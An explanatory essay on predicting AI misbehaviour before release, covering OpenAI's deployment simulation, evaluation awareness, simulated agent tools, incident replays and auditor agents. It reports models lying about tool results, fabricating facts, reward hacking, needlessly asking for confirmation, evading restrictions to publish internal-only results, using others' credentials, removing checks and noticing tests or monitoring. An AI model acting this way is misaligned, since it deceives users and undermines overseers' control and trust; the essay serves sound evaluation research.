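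Even if steering removed all of a model's suspicion, the model would still be reading an invented inbox that contains an affair and a plan to shut the model down. The score would estimate how the model behaves when it takes that situation at face value, not how it behaves in the situations users bring to it. Anthropic concluded from the Sonnet 4.5 experiments that it also needed to see the model act in fully realistic, high-stakes scenarios.

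## Building AI evaluations from real use

Developers can make a test more realistic by starting from real user conversations. In a method called deployment simulation, OpenAI gives a new model de-identified conversations that users had with an earlier model and has it write the next reply. OpenAI then uses the replies to forecast how often the new model will misbehave after release.

Unlike an airport, OpenAI can then check the forecast, because it can count many of its model's real failures in its chat records.

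### From old conversations to a forecast

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. They pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in a setting meant to match the real product.
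3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed before.
4. They fix a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour, and an AI grader counts how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast.
5. After release, they run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

The simulation covers only one reply, so it leaves out how a user might react to a bad one, for example by pushing further or complaining. Williams and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

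They analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the others were forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's results.

To protect privacy, the researchers used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Software first removed account details and identifying information, and the published results are all aggregate rates. The researchers also left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with file attachments, so the forecasts apply only to the remaining conversations. Rates for all users could differ, because people with something embarrassing or illegal to ask may be especially likely to opt out or use a temporary chat.

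Williams and colleagues use the same AI graders to produce the forecast and the figure they check it against. A grader that misses half of all lies will do so both before and after release, so the two figures can agree while both are too low. An accurate forecast is good evidence that the simulation resembles real use, but not that the graders are right.

### Predicting the direction of change

OpenAI already used a set of tests called Challenging Prompts in launch decisions. The tests were made from real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared them with deployment simulation on nine kinds of harmful content across three model releases. In 13 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in seven (54%). Across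 all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly for 84% of changes of that size.

Three of the six errors by Challenging Prompts were on extremism, where every model scored zero, so the test could not detect any change. This is a real weakness, but it affects only one category. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and Challenging Prompts in seven. When the real rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, the simulation was right in eight of 14 cases and Challenging Prompts in nine, so neither did much better than chance.

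### Predicting the rate

Williams and colleagues made retrospective forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real results. The table gives incidents per 100,000 replies for six of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
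| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation did best on lying about tools, correctly forecasting that the rate would triple. It forecast that the rate of fabricated facts would halve, but that rate rose by a fifth.

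OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (Williams et al., 2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts, and a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale. The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always about 100 times as common as others. For GPT-5.4, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue.

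They tested that simple assumption formally. If a misbehaviour appears in K of N real replies and the forecast rate was p, the forecast's score is

−[K·ln p + (N − K)·ln(1 − p)] / N

A lower score is better because it means the forecast made the real count less surprising. The simulation scored better than the old rates on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The study therefore found no significant gain over assuming the old rates would hold. However, the average depends heavily on a few common misbehaviours, and excluding fabricated facts would have given the simulation the better average.

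Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where the real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, and that its error was smaller than the old rate's in eight of those 11 cases. But the old rate is bound to do badly in those cases, since by definition it is wrong by at least that factor. A developer also can't identify those cases before release.

Before release, the developer does know which rates the simulation forecasts will change. For GPT-5.4, it forecast that the rates of eight kinds of misbehaviour would change by a factor of at least 1.5. For four of them, the forecast was closer to the actual rate than the old rate was, and for the other four it was further off. Eight is a small sample, but on this record a forecast of a large change is a good reason to investigate, though the forecast rate itself is not yet reliable.

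The simulation compared more favourably with Challenging Prompts. It gave better estimates for six of the nine kinds of harmful content and had a better average score (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues do not treat this as confirmed, because they had to correct an error in the Challenging Prompts estimates after seeing the real results. That correction and another, to the old rate for fabricated facts, both made their own method look worse.

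They filed a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, but those did not significantly beat either alternative. The forecasts in the table come from an improved version that they filed on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. Filing before looking at the results protects against fitting the forecasts to the outcome, but it is not quite the same as predicting a model's behaviour before release.

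### The calculator error

The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, which means earning a good grade in training without doing what the developer wanted. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, down from 11.0 for GPT-5.2, but the real rate rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

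An error like this could have two sources. People may have used GPT-5.4 for different things than GPT-5.2, or the simulated setting, including its tools, may have differed from the real product. To separate these, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own period of use. Let F be the original forecast, R the rate in this replay and A the actual rate. Then

A/F = (R/F) × (A/R)

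Only the conversations differ between F and R, so R/F measures the effect of changed use. R and A use conversations from the same period, so A/R measures how far the simulated setting departs from the real one. The two effects can cancel out, making a forecast right by luck, as would happen if changed use doubled a rate and a flaw in the simulated setting halved it.

For GPT-5.4, changes in use accounted for a factor of at most about 2.5 in any kind of misbehaviour. The simulated setting must therefore account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator error (21 divided by 2.5). Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a mismatch, since fixed, between the software they used to generate the replies and the real product's. If they are right, later forecasts should be much better, but confirming this requires another release.

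The small effect of changed use is encouraging, but it was found in similar chat models released within a few months of one another. If a new model could suddenly run a user's business accounts, people would bring it tasks that appear nowhere in the old conversations. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their results provide no evidence of how well the method would work after such a large change in capability.

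The way people use a model also changes while it is on the market. The rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Some of this variation may come from OpenAI's adjustments, such as changes to the standing instructions it gives the model. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling only the most recent conversations, though this would make the sample smaller and perhaps more seasonal.

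### Whether the model notices

Real conversations contain few of the clues that reveal a staged test. To check this, Williams and colleagues asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, but according to OpenAI, it labelled only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones that way. The real conversations it mislabelled were mostly from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

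Monitors also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for remarks that it was in an alignment test, and for any thoughts about graders or oversight. Both were roughly 100 to 1,000 times as common in traditional alignment tests as in real use. In the simulation, all three measures were within a factor of 2.6 of their real values. Remarks about being in an alignment test appeared in 0.018% of real conversations, and therefore in less than 0.05% of simulated ones.

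In that check, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. Before a release, the new model has to continue conversations in which a different model wrote the earlier replies, and it might notice the change in style. The GPT-5.4 forecast suggests this is not a serious problem in ordinary chat. When GPT-5.4 continued GPT-5.2's conversations, it voiced awareness of a test 2.7 times per 100,000 replies, compared with 2.2 in real use. A model could still suspect a test without writing it down, and none of these figures would show that.

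Agents are harder to simulate. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that depend on files and websites that have since changed. Testing an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm the test was meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another AI model make up the tools' responses.

The researchers tried this on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' work with Codex. A judge model saw a real run and a simulated one and had to say which was real. At first, it mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then let the model that imitated the tools consult the original run, a copy of the code as it was at the time and a database of past tool calls, and gave it read-only access to network services. The judge's error rate rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing.

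That is a large improvement, but the researchers had spent eight rounds adjusting the simulator and the judge against each other, and both were versions of GPT-5.4. A newer model might notice flaws that this judge missed. The original run is also least useful when the new model takes a different path from the old one, which is when new misbehaviour is most likely to appear. In December 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that inconsistent responses from simulated tools can still reveal a test, even when the task came from real use.

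The researchers also found that GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often when it repeated its own coding tasks with simulated tools as it had with real ones. Using the same method, they forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more in most categories. They do not compare this forecast with GPT-5.5's later behaviour, so the method's accuracy for a new agent remains unknown.

### Failures too rare to appear

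A simulation can find only failures that occur in the conversations it samples. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Even if the sample contained no such failures, the true rate could be up to three in a million under the rule of three. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. Many acts that worry safety researchers most, such as sabotage, may be rarer than that.

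The search for new kinds of misbehaviour is less sensitive still. Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4, found no new kind of misalignment, and concluded that none occurred in more than about one reply in 35,000. Their calculation assumes that the audit would detect any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times. The only direct support for that assumption is a check on calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. The audit would have found this behaviour before release, but it was fairly common, and the researchers already knew about it when they ran the check.

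They suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this afterwards. Suppose 1% of conversations concern dangerous subjects, and a model fails badly in one in 100,000 of those and never elsewhere. A random sample of a million conversations would contain 10,000 dangerous ones and, on average, 0.1 failures. A sample of a million dangerous conversations would contain about ten failures. Dividing the failure rate in that sample by 100 would give the rate for all conversations, one in 10 million. The method works only if the developer knows which subjects to sample. If the failures occur in conversations about cooking, a sample of dangerous subjects will miss them.

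### Public conversations

Outside evaluators don't have OpenAI's records, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators gave people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish the anonymised transcripts. Three GPT-5 models each wrote new final replies for 100,000 of these conversations.

The average forecast from WildChat was wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more 63.9% of the time. That is better than chance, but an outsider relying on them would still choose the wrong model more than a third of the time.

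Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either, although some misbehaviour is hard to detect without it. A reply with an invented fact may look like an honest mistake unless the reasoning shows that the invention was deliberate. Without the reasoning, the average error for the deceptive kinds of misbehaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference was not statistically significant.

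WildChat may also suit OpenAI's models better than other companies', because it consists of conversations with ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues ask other developers to check how well public data predicts their models' behaviour. Only the developers can do this, because outsiders don't have the real rates to compare their forecasts with. WildChat works best for finding large differences between models and would be a poor basis for certifying that a particular failure is rare.

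### Tests built from incidents

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes failures that the company's existing tests had missed in a model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI had given the model to a limited number of its own staff. Earlier models stopped and reported back when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case, it spent an hour finding a way around its restrictions and then published results that its user had told it to share only inside the company.

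A test made of short tasks or a simulation that ends after one reply would probably miss this, because the model needs time to keep trying. If each action looks harmless on its own, a grader has to read the whole session to see what the model is doing.

OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks and added a monitor that reviews entire sessions and can halt them. It says better results on the new tests led to safer behaviour in use, but it gives no figures. It made several changes before restoring access, so the improvement is hard to credit to any one of them.

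Replaying past incidents can exaggerate an improvement. Suppose a model misbehaves at random in 10% of 1,000 tasks, and the developer turns the 100 failures into a test. If the same model, unchanged, repeats those 100 tasks, it will fail about ten of them, and the developer may think that 90% of the problem has gone. The developer can avoid this mistake by also running the old version on the replay.

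OpenAI replayed a small set of incidents, mainly to test its new monitoring, and reports that the safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before. It judged the missed actions to be of low severity. This result is less open to the same mistake because it measures the share of misaligned actions that the safeguards caught, not how many the model took. But OpenAI built the safeguards in response to these same incidents, so they may do less well against a new kind of failure.

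### Scenarios seeded from real work

Anthropic also starts some of its tests from real internal transcripts and runs them on realistic infrastructure, according to Kumari's account of its 2026 Risk Report. Such tests let a developer stage situations that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for, but they don't measure how often those situations arise.

The best evidence on whether models can recognise this kind of test comes from the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute took records of their own staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a language model summarise the tasks, and then staged those tasks again in a simulated environment. Models that compared a staged run with a real one could hardly tell which was the test. The most successful, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than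 chance.

But when the researchers used the same environment to give models an opportunity to sabotage safety research, every model they asked judged those runs more test-like than real work. Realistic files and tools don't help much if the task itself is suspicious. The researchers argue that such a test can still be fair, because the same task would arouse the same suspicion in real use. This argument is good for tasks that come up at work, but weaker for situations no model has yet faced outside a test, since nobody knows what the real version would look like.

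Anthropic does not want to rely on realistic scenarios alone because, according to Kumari, it considers its measures of evaluation awareness imperfect. It also has arguments for safety that don't depend on such tests, including monitoring models in real use. However, the Risk Report warns that models may understand how Anthropic monitors them better than researchers believe. If so, the monitoring could fail for much the same reason as the tests.

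In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi says he thinks evaluation awareness could undermine Anthropic's alignment assessments more than the company acknowledges, particularly if a model is dangerous. He also doubts that Anthropic's monitoring would catch serious misbehaviour. Its models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and Anthropic did not notice until events at OpenAI prompted it to carry out a large review.

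For the review, Anthropic used an AI agent to search roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It later discovered that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth. These incidents happened in tests, so they are only indirect evidence about the monitoring of real use, but they show that a company can have a record of a serious failure for months without knowing it.

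### Auditor agents

OpenAI and Anthropic also use AI agents as auditors to search for failures. In its December 2026 account of how it measures alignment, OpenAI describes giving these auditors a lot of computing power. An auditor sets up a task, watches what the model does, then changes the task or its surroundings and tries again. Auditors have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing records to replace lost ones without telling the user.

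Auditors can find failures that are too rare to show up in a sample of real conversations, or too harmful to wait for. But like a red team that revises its attacks, they find more failures the harder they search, so the number they find doesn't show how often failures happen in ordinary use.

Even equal effort would not guarantee a fair comparison. Anthropic notes that one model may seem better than another partly because the auditor never found the version of the situation most likely to make it fail. How much a failure matters also depends on whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in real use and whether the model would behave the same way there.

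Anthropic has tried to make its audits more like real use. It added a classifier to its auditing tool, Petri, to check the auditor's behaviour at every turn and step in when something looks unrealistic. It also rewrote the auditor's starting instructions. Anthropic expects this to reduce models' unspoken suspicion that they are being tested, but it has no concrete evidence yet of how much.

OpenAI turns some of its auditors' discoveries into fixed tests so it can compare later models on the same cases. A fixed test gives a failure rate for those cases only. To estimate the rate in real use, OpenAI would also need to find out how often users' work leads to similar situations, for instance by searching the de-identified conversations it already samples for deployment simulation.
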